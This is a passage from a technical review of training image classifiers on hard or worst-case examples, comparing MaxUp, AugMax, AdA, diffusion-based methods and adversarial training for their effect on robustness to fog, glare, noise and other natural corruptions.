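Worst-of-k selection does not need a special generator. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, applied it to ordinary random augmentation. For each image they make m random copies x′_1, …, x′_m and minimise the loss of the worst:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{i\le m} L(x'_i,\theta)\Big]$$

MaxUp runs a forward pass on each of an image's m copies but a backward pass only on the copy with the highest loss, so it takes less computation than training on all m. Because it chooses among copies of the same image, every image stays in the training set, whereas OHEM chooses among unrelated images or regions and so shifts training towards the difficult ones.

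Gong and colleagues worked out the effect when the copies differ only by a small amount of Gaussian pixel noise with standard deviation σ. To a first approximation, noise ε changes the loss by the product of ε and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Averaged over random noise, these changes cancel. The maximum keeps the largest of them, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le m} L(x'_i,\theta)\Big] \approx L(x,\theta) + c_m\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_x L(x,\theta)\|$$

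The added term, which random augmentation lacks, penalises a network whose loss changes quickly when the image changes slightly. The constant c_m grows only as the square root of log m, where m is the number of copies. It is about 1.03 for 4 copies, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100, so the first few copies add the most.

The same approximation suggests why a few random draws can be a reasonable search over z but a poor one over pixels. In d dimensions, a random step has a typical length of σ√d, and a step of that length along the gradient would raise the loss by σ√d times the gradient's size. The best of ten random steps raises it by 1.54σ times the gradient's size. That is a little over half of what the gradient step achieves with eight nuisance numbers, but about 3% with the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image. The approximation may fail for severe fog, which is not a small change.

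Gong and colleagues designed MaxUp to improve clean accuracy, and the gains were small. With four copies per image, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.6% to 78.9%, and a much larger network's rose from 85.57% to 85.80%. They tested robustness to adversarial changes but not to natural corruption.

### AugMax: random operations, optimised mixing

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, argue that training images should be both hard and diverse. They started from AugMix, which puts an image through several chains of simple operations, usually three chains of one to three operations each, and blends the results with the original:

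$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\,x + m\sum_{i} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Here c_i is a chain, the weights w_i sum to one, and m is the share of the altered image in the final blend. The operations include rotation and reducing the number of colours, but exclude any that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. AugMix picks everything at random, while AugMax picks only the operations at random and chooses m and the weights by gradient search, taking ten steps on small images and five on ImageNet. With three chains the search has only three free numbers, so the randomly chosen operations tightly limit the images it can produce.

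To illustrate why altered images need to be both varied and hard, Wang and colleagues plotted how a network trained on clean images represents them. AugMix images were widely spread, but few lay near the border between classes. PGD images clustered in a small region at the border. AugMax images were spread out and included many hard cases.

They then compared ways of combining random choice with search, using the network ResNet-18, with CIFAR-100 for clean accuracy and CIFAR-100-C for corruption accuracy.

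| Training | What the search chooses | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| AugMix | nothing | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| AugMax | mixing weights | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| AdvMix | strength of the operations | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| AdvMax | strength and mixing weights | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| Adversarial training | pixel changes | 60.9% | 47.7% |

The results support training on diverse examples more strongly than training on hard ones. AugMix, which does no search, gained 14 points over standard training, and AugMax gained only 1.3 more. Letting the search set the strength of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation, made the results worse. When the search controlled both strength and mixing, corruption accuracy was 10 points lower than with standard training. The search may have chosen distortions so strong that the images were no longer useful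 for learning.

Part of AugMax's gain comes from a change to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using their mean and variance across a batch. AugMax images vary so much that shared statistics describe them poorly, so Wang and colleagues designed a layer called DuBIN. It normalises half of the channels with separate batch statistics for clean and altered images, and the other half with statistics computed for each image. They tested DuBIN's contribution with a Wide ResNet, averaging over three runs.

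| Training | Normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | ordinary batch | 89.0% | 64.6% |
| AugMix | DuBIN | 89.7% | 65.0% |
| AugMax | separate batch statistics only | 89.6% | 65.1% |
| AugMax | DuBIN | 90.7% | 66.4% |

Without DuBIN, AugMax beat ordinary AugMix by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, about the same as the standard deviation between AugMax's runs. With DuBIN, AugMax beat ordinary AugMix by 1.7 points, but adding DuBIN to AugMix also gained 0.7 points. When both methods used DuBIN, the search added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on CIFAR-100-C.

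AugMax's largest gain on CIFAR-10-C was 3.03 points with a ResNeXt network, which includes the effect of the new layer. The gain with ResNet-18 was 0.87 points. On ImageNet-C, AugMax raised accuracy from 34.6% to 35.0%. Wang and colleagues also combined AugMax with DeepAugment, a random method that distorts images by passing them through damaged neural networks. This raised accuracy from 45.8% to 46.6% (0.71 points before rounding) but lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.9 points. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix had raised accuracy by 11 points, again without searching for hard examples.

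AugMax is much faster than adversarial training. An epoch of ImageNet training with ResNet-18 took 5,264 seconds with AugMax, compared with 3,622 for AugMix and 37,162 for adversarial training.

Searching within a single type of corruption did less well in the same study. Adversarial noise training, which learns the most damaging noise settings, reached 35.3% accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions in Tiny ImageNet-C, compared with 37.6% for AugMix and 38.7% for AugMax.

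### AdA: searching over the weights of image networks

AdversarialAugment (AdA) has a far larger search space. Calian and colleagues take a network that turns one image into another and change its weights until the classifier mislabels its output. They used four such networks. U-Net fills in missing pixels, EDSR enlarges low-resolution images, and VQ-VAE and CAE compress and reconstruct images. The smallest network has about 59,000 weights and the largest has 2.2 million.

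For each training image, the search runs as follows:

1. Make a small random change δ to the network's weights φ.
2. Pass the image through the changed network, classify the result, and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. In any layer where the change has become too large relative to the original weights, shrink it to the limit. Calian and colleagues found a limit of 1.5% suitable for CIFAR-10 with two of the networks.
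5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, ten times in all for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet.
6. Compare the output with the original image, using a standard measure of structural similarity. If they differ too much, blend some of the original back in.

Without these limits, the search could simply set every weight to zero and produce a blank image.

The table shows Calian and colleagues' ImageNet results with ResNet-50. They trained on small image crops to save computation, so these scores are comparable only with one another.

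| Training | mCE | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.4 | 74.9% |
| AdA with U-Net | 83.5 | 70.6% |
| AdA with VQ-VAE | 78.3 | 60.3% |
| AdA with EDSR | 79.6 | 73.1% |
| AdA with CAE | 86.4 | 56.7% |
| AdA with all four | 75.0 | 73.2% |
| AugMix | 77.1 | 74.3% |
| DeepAugment | 73.0 | 72.3% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 70.1 | 71.6% |
| The same, plus AdA with EDSR | 64.3 | 72.0% |
| The same, plus AdA with all four | 62.9 | 69.3% |

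With a single image network, AdA's mCE ranged from 78.3 to 86.4, and two of the four versions had a higher mCE than standard training. All four lowered clean accuracy, one by 18 points. Using all four networks together worked much better, which again suggests that variety matters.

DeepAugment is a useful comparison because it distorts two of the networks AdA uses, EDSR and CAE, with random, hand-written operations. It had a lower mCE than any version of AdA used alone. The comparison is inexact because DeepAugment also alters the networks' internal signals and allows different kinds of change to the weights.

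AdA was more useful as an addition to other augmentation methods. Adding AdA with all four networks to the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment lowered mCE by 7.2 points, but also lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. Adding AdA with EDSR alone lowered mCE by 5.7 points and slightly raised clean accuracy. Some hard examples can therefore help a network that already trains on varied random corruptions.

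However, the improvement did not extend to weather. When Calian and colleagues added AdA with all four networks, average error on ImageNet-C's digital corruptions fell from 59.1% to 44.3%. Error on noise and blur fell by 2 to 3 points, and error on the weather group, which includes brightness, rose from 44.7% to 44.9%. Networks that compress or enlarge images may be good at producing artefacts like the pixelation and compression in the digital group.

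A separate test of coverage partly supports this explanation. For each of 640 CIFAR-10-C images, Calian and colleagues adjusted the weights of EDSR or CAE to turn the clean version into the corrupted one. Both networks could approximate most corruptions well, but not brightness or snow. But coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because AdA with EDSR alone cut the average error on CIFAR-10-C's weather corruptions from 19.8% to 10.8%.

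The extra benefit also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10-C, where Calian and colleagues report plain error rates, AugMix and DeepAugment together reached 7.99%, and adding AdA with EDSR lowered this only to 7.83%. VQ-VAE and CAE increased the error there, probably because both blur fine detail and tiny images have little of it.

AdA also takes a lot of computation. Every search step needs a forward and a backward pass through both the image network and the classifier. Each image needs its own set of weight changes, so each processor could search for only one ImageNet example at a time.

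### Searches with diffusion models

More recent work generates hard images with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, another network can steer the picture towards some property. Diffusion models can create new scenes, whereas the methods above alter existing photographs. A new scene doesn't come with a known label, so anyone training on it has to assume that it shows what was requested.

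*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a training loop that uses no real images. It first trains a classifier on a set of generated images. Whenever the classifier stops improving, the loop generates more, steering the diffusion model towards images on which the current classifier has high entropy, meaning it spreads its probability over several classes. A coefficient ω sets the steering strength, and ω = 0 gives ordinary random generation.

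Searching for high-entropy images would tend to miss confident mistakes, which are especially dangerous in a car. If a classifier assigns nearly all its probability to "speed-limit sign" when shown a snow-covered stop sign, its loss is high but its entropy is low. But entropy has the advantage of not needing a correct label for the picture.

*Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data* (2024) instead gives the generator a difficulty score as an input. A generator adjusted to match a particular dataset tends to repeat that dataset's most common patterns, which the classifier has already learned. The score addresses this by letting the user request harder images, without always requesting the hardest.

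*NatADiff* (2025) generated images meant to fool classifiers and found that stronger steering fooled the classifiers more often but made the images less varied. A training set built with strong steering could have the same lack of diversity that Wang and colleagues saw in PGD images.

There is still little evidence on whether diffusion searches help against fog, glare or sensor noise. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that generated images still differ from real ones in quality and appearance, which limits their value for training. It also notes that researchers have not extensively studied how generated images affect corruption robustness.

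## Why hard examples can help, and when they do harm

There are two arguments for training on hard examples. The first is that the average loss can't exceed the worst loss, so limiting the worst loss also limits the average. The second is that hard examples train a network to rely on features that survive corruption. Both arguments depend on conditions that often fail in practice, and when those conditions fail, training on hard examples can produce a worse network than ordinary training would.

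### The worst-case bound

Let ℓ(z) be a network's average loss on images with corruption z, and suppose that ℓ(z) is at most ε for every z in Z, the set of corruptions that the search covers. If corruption z occurs with probability p(z), and these probabilities add up to one over Z, then

$$\sum_{z\in Z} p(z)\,\ell(z)\;\le\;\sum_{z\in Z} p(z)\,\varepsilon\;=\;\varepsilon$$

The bound holds for any mixture, so an engineer doesn't need to know how often glare or darkness will occur. This is useful for a car, which may be driven in far more darkness during a northern winter than its training data contained.

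Suppose that an engineer has to choose between two models and has measured their losses in three conditions.

| Condition | Frequency | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Glare | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Night | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Worst | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Model A has the lower average loss and model B has the lower worst-case loss. The better choice depends on how far the frequencies of the three conditions might change. If glare and night stay equally common, B has the lower average once they make up more than a quarter of all images. B's average cannot exceed 0.5 under any mixture, while A's could approach 1.0 on a long drive into low sun.

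Neither figure predicts the loss under motion blur, which is outside Z. If a tenth of the images were blurred and B's loss on them were 4.0, its average loss would be 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.69, well above 0.5. The table doesn't show whether Model A would do better or worse than B on those images.

Even inside Z, success on the training images does not guarantee success on new ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, derive a bound that includes this gap. Let R be the share of images that at least one corruption in Z causes the network to misclassify. With probability at least 1 − δ,

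$$R_{\text{new}}\;\le\;R_{\text{train}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Theta|+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here n is the number of training images and |Θ| is the number of different networks that training could produce. For a network with 11 million 32-bit weights and 50,000 training images, the square root is about 49, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The formula is much more informative when an engineer tests 100 finished networks on 50,000 fresh images. With δ at 5%, the square root is then about 0.009. In practice, assurance about new images has to come from testing on them, even if training has reduced the worst-case loss to almost zero.

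The derivation also assumes that the corruptions that do the most damage on training images do the most damage on new images, which Wang, Huang and colleagues admit looks strong. It further assumes that no corruption in Z changes an image's correct label. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, a 2022 version of the work, treats this as a basic requirement of any data augmentation. Searching for high-loss corruptions is especially likely to violate this requirement.

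### Accuracy inside and outside the search set

Wang, Huang and colleagues also tested models on image changes outside Z. In training, they applied small sets of changes to MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and at each step used whichever version had the highest loss. The texture set removed fine detail to varying degrees, the rotation set turned images clockwise by up to 60 degrees, and the contrast set reduced the range of pixel values and included negatives. The tests outside Z removed even more detail, turned images anticlockwise, or combined low contrast with extra brightness.

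In the table, accuracy inside Z is the share of images the network classified correctly for every version in the set. Accuracy outside Z is an ordinary average.

| Data and type of change | Inside Z, standard training | Inside Z, worst-case training | Outside Z, standard training | Outside Z, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, texture | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, rotation | 29.6% | 94.1% | 89.1% | 59.8% |
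| MNIST, contrast | 27.0% | 44.7% | 29.9% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-10, texture | 32.2% | 58.1% | 30.8% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 8.7% | 60.1% | 46.3% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 20.8% | 67.1% | 26.1% | 55.4% |

Worst-case training improved accuracy inside Z every time. Outside Z, it helped with texture and contrast but not with rotation, and it lowered accuracy on digits rotated anticlockwise by 29 points. The outcome may depend on how closely the new corruption resembles those in training. Removing more detail extends a change the network has already seen, while an anticlockwise turn goes in the opposite direction from the rotations in training.

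The large loss on rotated digits was avoidable. Training on a fixed 60-degree turn, with no search, gave 93.4% accuracy inside Z and 87.1% outside. Worst-case training reached 98.8% and 94.2% when it included a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its altered version. On CIFAR-10, the same penalty only brought accuracy outside the rotation set back to about the level of standard training.

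### The fragile-cue argument

A cue is any property of an image that helps to predict its label. A network might recognise a stop sign by its red colour or by its eight-sided outline. In daylight both cues work, so ordinary training does little to make the network favour the outline. Under an orange street lamp, the colour can mislead, but the outline remains reliable. The argument for hard examples is that they expose unreliable cues such as colour and train the network to use more reliable ones.

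A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a classifier decides whether an image shows a stop sign by adding up two cues:

$$s = w_r\,r + w_f\,f$$

The outline r and the colour f are both +1 for a stop sign and −1 for any other sign. The correct label y is also +1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The network starts with w_r = 1 and w_f = 2, so it relies mainly on colour.

On a clean image, ys is 3. The gradient for each weight has size 0.047, and a training step raises both weights slightly. If the lighting reverses the colour cue, ys falls to −1 and the gradient's size rises to 0.73. The step then raises the outline weight and lowers the colour weight. One such image cancels the effect of about 15 clean ones on the colour weight. If the lighting only removes the colour, so that f = 0, the step raises the outline weight but leaves the colour weight unchanged.

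Random augmentation also teaches a network to rely less on unreliable cues, but more slowly than training on hard examples does. If one lighting change in ten reverses the colour cue, a single random draw has a 10% chance of being such a change, while the worst of ten draws has a 65% chance. Both methods can also teach the network to ignore cues that are still useful, as can happen with colour when the training images have varied lighting.

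### Tests with shape and texture

The best-known evidence for the argument concerns shape and texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs in other visual styles, which changed surface texture but kept the outlines of objects. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that networks trained on these images relied more on shape and became more robust to corruption. Many researchers concluded that the reliance on shape caused the robustness.

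Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested that conclusion in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by changing shape and style separately. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, using repainted images as well as edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of an image's outlines with no texture. Training on any altered images ended with a stage that also included ordinary photographs, and all the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images.

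They measured each network's reliance on shape with 100 images that each combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The table shows how many of these each network classified by shape, and its average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training images | Classified by shape | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
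| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Edge maps made the network rely much more on shape but slightly reduced its accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network made only 22 decisions by shape. Across the six networks, the correlation between reliance on shape and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.04. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that the reliance on shape was a by-product. This fits AugMax's small gain over AugMix.

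Another of their experiments further supports the fragile-cue argument. They took a network trained on photographs and used images with one type of corruption to adjust only the scale and shift settings of its normalisation layers, leaving the filters that detect features unchanged. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur and from 66.6% to 81.0% on frost. The network seems to have already learned features that survive blur and frost but given them too little weight. Because each test used the same type of corruption as the adjustment, the result does not show that such reweighting would help with an unseen corruption.

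It is also unclear whether texture was the fragile cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the mixed images spread the texture of one class over the whole picture, including the background, which favours classifying by texture. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. An older version of ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a finer grid, which breaks up the shapes of small parts. People kept 76% with the finer grid.

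A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% with the finer grid. The dependence on small shapes therefore came largely from the training method, and better training reduced it without a search for hard examples. Burgert and colleagues also found that reliance on cues varied between fields. Satellite-image models depended more on texture than models of everyday photographs did, so a cue that is fragile in one application may matter little in another.

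### Tests with spatial frequency

Another way to separate cues is by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across an image, such as haze or a broad shadow, while high frequencies carry edges and fine grain. Many lighting effects mainly alter low frequencies, and sensor noise has much of its effect on high ones.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of making fine detail less reliable during training. Adding copies of ImageNet images with the high frequencies removed lowered mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 76.3. Corruption error fell from 65 to 58 for brightness and from 75 to 69 for fog, but stayed at 79 for Gaussian noise. These copies all had a fixed amount of detail removed. The paper also reports results from searching over the amount to remove, but they are hard to interpret because two tables assign the best mCE, 64.6, to different methods.

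In other tasks, low frequencies are the fragile cue. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks in which texture identifies the class. Even the mildest fog in ImageNet-C reduced accuracy by up to 70%, and removing low frequencies from the images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. The networks had learned to rely on gradual variations in brightness, which fog greatly alters.

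Reducing reliance on one band of frequencies can increase reliance on another. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a training schedule that begins with low-frequency content and adds fine detail later. This schedule made the model more robust to brightness, contrast, fog and frost, but more sensitive to high-frequency corruptions such as noise. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that relying on a few frequencies can help or harm, depending on the test. The network that relied on a few frequencies most was also the most robust to adversarial changes.

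These results limit the fragile-cue argument. Hard examples can teach a network to rely on cues that survive the corruptions used in training, but a different corruption may destroy those cues. A network that has learned to ignore gradual changes in brightness could perform better in fog and still fail under sensor noise.

### Robustness that appears early and then fades

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that networks may learn features that withstand corruption early in ordinary training and then lose them. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared the internal signals that clean and corrupted versions of the same images produced in a ResNet-18 at different points in its training. In the first layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges, the signals were most alike early on and gradually diverged, with greater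 divergence for more severe corruption. The signals in deeper layers did not diverge in this way.

They then froze the first layers at an early, middle or late stage of training and retrained the rest of the network. Disturbing the input images changed the loss less in networks whose first layers were frozen at the early stage. This is better evidence than the comparison of signals because it tests whether the state of the first layers affects the finished network.

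Yang and colleagues used the finding in two training methods. One freezes the first layers early in training. The other later restores those layers to an earlier saved state, then lets them change only slowly. With ResNet-50, freezing raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and restoring raised it to 43.1%. The resulting networks appeared to rely more on overall shape and made fewer errors when the researchers disturbed medium and high frequencies.

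In tests that varied the freezing point from epoch 0 to epoch 40, earlier freezing worked slightly better. This fits poorly with the proposed explanation, because at epoch 0 the first layers have had no time to learn robust features. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from preventing those layers from fitting the training images too closely.

The gains were smaller when the methods were combined with augmentation or tested on real bad weather. When training already included AugMix, restoring the first layers lowered mCE from 71.7 to 68.9 but reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.1%. On ACDC's real street scenes, the methods raised one network's average segmentation score from 42.4 to 42.5 and another's from 38.9 to 39.6. Their scores at night rose by 0.9 and 1.6 points respectively, but scores in rain fell by 0.8 points for both networks.

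When Yang and colleagues examined networks trained with AugMix and two other augmentation recipes, they found nearly all of the improvement in the deeper layers. The first layers were about as sensitive to corruption as before, which suggests a weakness in training on altered images. The study did not involve hard examples, so it supports the fragile-cue argument only indirectly, and it is unknown whether hard examples would change the first layers more.

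### When the search picks unreadable images

A search for high loss can find images that no longer contain the information needed to classify them. For example, if there are 14 equally common types of traffic sign and overexposure turns every sign white, the best a network can do is give each type a probability of 1/14, for a loss of 2.64. A readable version of the sign to which the network gives a probability of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. Worst-of-k selection will therefore choose the white image, and will keep doing so however well the network learns.

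Searching over more random draws for the hardest image makes it more likely that the chosen image is unreadable. If 5% of random draws are unreadable, random augmentation trains on an unreadable image 5% of the time. The worst of ten draws will be unreadable about 40% of the time, and the worst of 50 about 92% of the time. The network learns nothing about recognising signs from these images, and could even learn to associate a patch of glare with whichever sign was most often behind it in training.

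Wang, Huang and colleagues' contrast experiment included images with pixel values divided by two or by four, along with negatives of both. When a measure of the network's consistency on CIFAR-10 was lower than expected, they counted how often their search chose each version. It chose the milder versions only 10 to 15% as often as the harsher ones, but in the texture and rotation experiments it chose all versions about equally often.

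Worst-case training with the contrast set still worked well on CIFAR-10 (see the table of results inside and outside Z), but on MNIST it reduced clean accuracy from 99.2% to 84.0% in one set of results and to 53.6% in another. Training on ordinary images and their full-contrast negatives, without a search, kept clean accuracy at about 99%.

Dividing pixel values by four does not erase an image, because a network could in principle multiply them back. So although the search in this experiment neglected milder corruptions, it did not settle on images with no content left. Thick fog or strong overexposure could do more harm because the lost detail cannot be recovered. The obvious protection is to limit severity, and AdA's rule of blending back some of the original image serves the same purpose. If the limits are too strict, however, the search will miss difficult conditions in which a person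 could still make out the scene.

### Hard examples that a network can only memorise

A network can memorise a hard image that is mislabelled or unlike the rest of its class, but this does not help it classify new images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in adversarial training in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training.

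To test for memorisation, they trained one network on all the images and another on all but the 5,000 hardest, then attacked both networks on those 5,000. The first network reached up to 100% accuracy on them, and the second scored 0%. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many correctly under attack. The hard images apparently had little in common with the rest of the data that could help a network resist attack.

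They then gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. If the network had been using these images to learn something general about resisting attacks, false labels should have done serious damage.

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with their own labels | 86.8% | 46.1% |
| Given random labels | 82.3% | 45.7% |
| Removed | 86.0% | 48.8% |

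Random labels on the hard images barely changed accuracy under attack, and removing those images improved it, but random labels on the easiest images made the network less robust as training went on. The hard images did help clean accuracy somewhat, since giving them false labels cut it by 4.5 points and removing them cut it by 0.8 points.

Lee and colleagues attribute the result partly to how an attack affects images near the border between classes. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives the correct answer a score of 1 for a hard image and 4 for an easy one. The gradient at the output is then 0.27 for the hard image and 0.02 for the easy one. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises the gradients to 0.50 and 0.05. The gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45, so hard images influence training even more.

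The study concerns adversarial training, but several of its results suggest that hard examples would do less harm in training against natural corruption. Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 images gave a test accuracy of 77.6%, compared with 78.5% for the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave an accuracy under attack of only 8.7%, compared with 39.6% for the easiest.

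The benefit of removing hard images also disappeared as the attacks became weaker. The table gives accuracy under attack when Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images late in training. The attack size is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack size | All images | Hardest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 82.7% |

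Natural corruption also differs from these attacks in that a program that adds new snow or glare each time gives the network many versions of an image, which makes any one of them harder to memorise. But severe corruption might remove every reliable cue from images that were already difficult, leaving the network little to do but memorise them. The risk probably depends on how many images remain readable at the severities the search allows.

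Removing the hard images is crude because the right number to remove varies with the data and the strength of the attack. Lee and colleagues instead made the training labels less certain for harder images. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the target probability for the correct class fell from 1 for the easiest image to 0.5 for the hardest, with the remainder spread over the other classes. This raised accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 54.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.1%. Softening all labels equally, by about the same average amount, gave only 52.0% accuracy under attack. A similar rule might suit images in thick fog or strong glare, where certainty about the label is often unjustified, but Lee and colleagues tested theirs only against adversarial attacks.

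## What adversarial training does against natural corruption

Adversarial training creates hard examples by making tiny pixel changes to images, none of which resembles glare or fog. It could still help against natural corruption if learning to resist the worst of these changes makes a network more stable in general. Early studies reached different conclusions about whether this happens. They used different datasets and tested networks built to resist attacks, but did not measure what size of pixel change works best against corruption.

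### The objective and the PGD search

Adversarial training uses the same minimum over a maximum as the searches over corruptions, but limits the search to small pixel changes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here δ lists the change to every pixel value, ε is the limit on the size of δ, also called the radius, and p sets how that size is measured. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any pixel value. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a radius of 8/255 with p = ∞ lets the search change every value by up to eight steps.

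Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum by repeating one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big[\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves δ back to the edge of the allowed set if a step takes it outside. When p = ∞, most implementations use only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every pixel value up or down by α. With α at 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there.

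Ten PGD steps plus the weight update take about eleven times as much computation as standard training, while a single large step plus the update takes twice as much. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, used the single step for small radii, where it works as well as PGD. At larger radii, a network can learn to resist the single-step attack while remaining vulnerable to PGD.

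### Realistic corruptions lie far outside the radius

Brightening an image by a tenth of the pixel range moves each value by about 25/255, roughly three times the usual adversarial training radius of 8/255. Other corruptions can change an image much more. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph of rose hips with noise, motion blur and a change in saturation. Each version was 240/255 from the original but still clearly showed rose hips.

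Increasing the radius to include such images would not work, because a fourth change of the same size turned the photograph into a picture of something else. A network trained with that radius would have to give the same answer for the original photograph and the changed one. The size of a pixel change does not show whether it alters the content of the image.

The worst-case bound therefore does not cover fog or glare. If adversarial training helps against them, it must be because robustness to tiny changes extends to much larger ones.

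### The argument from random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a reason to expect this. Suppose that the border between correct and incorrect answers is a flat plane at distance d from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then pushes the image across the border with probability

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

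where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the border is only 0.23 away. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, but most of that movement runs parallel to the border. An attacker can head straight for it.

If adversarial training doubled the distance to the border, the same noise would cause errors about twice in a million attempts instead of once in a hundred. Training on tiny changes could therefore protect against much larger random ones.

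Ford and colleagues found that the formula described several real networks fairly well, even though their borders are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest misclassified image. Most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction. A network for handwritten digits was an exception. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy in Gaussian noise from 96.9% to 78.2%, apparently because it had learned to resist small changes by converting pixels to black or white.

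On CIFAR-10-C, excluding the Gaussian noise corruption, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training on random Gaussian noise raised it to 81.2%. Adversarial training helped greatly with some kinds of blur, raising accuracy on glass blur from 51.1% to 80.2%. However, it lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%, and on the most severe fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. The theory concerns Gaussian noise, so it gives no reason to expect improvement on contrast or fog.

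### Lower accuracy on ImageNet-C

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite overall result on ImageNet-C. They tested two networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The larger one had an added layer for removing noise.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
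|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| Brightness | 68.0% | 51.1% | 71.2% | 58.8% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |

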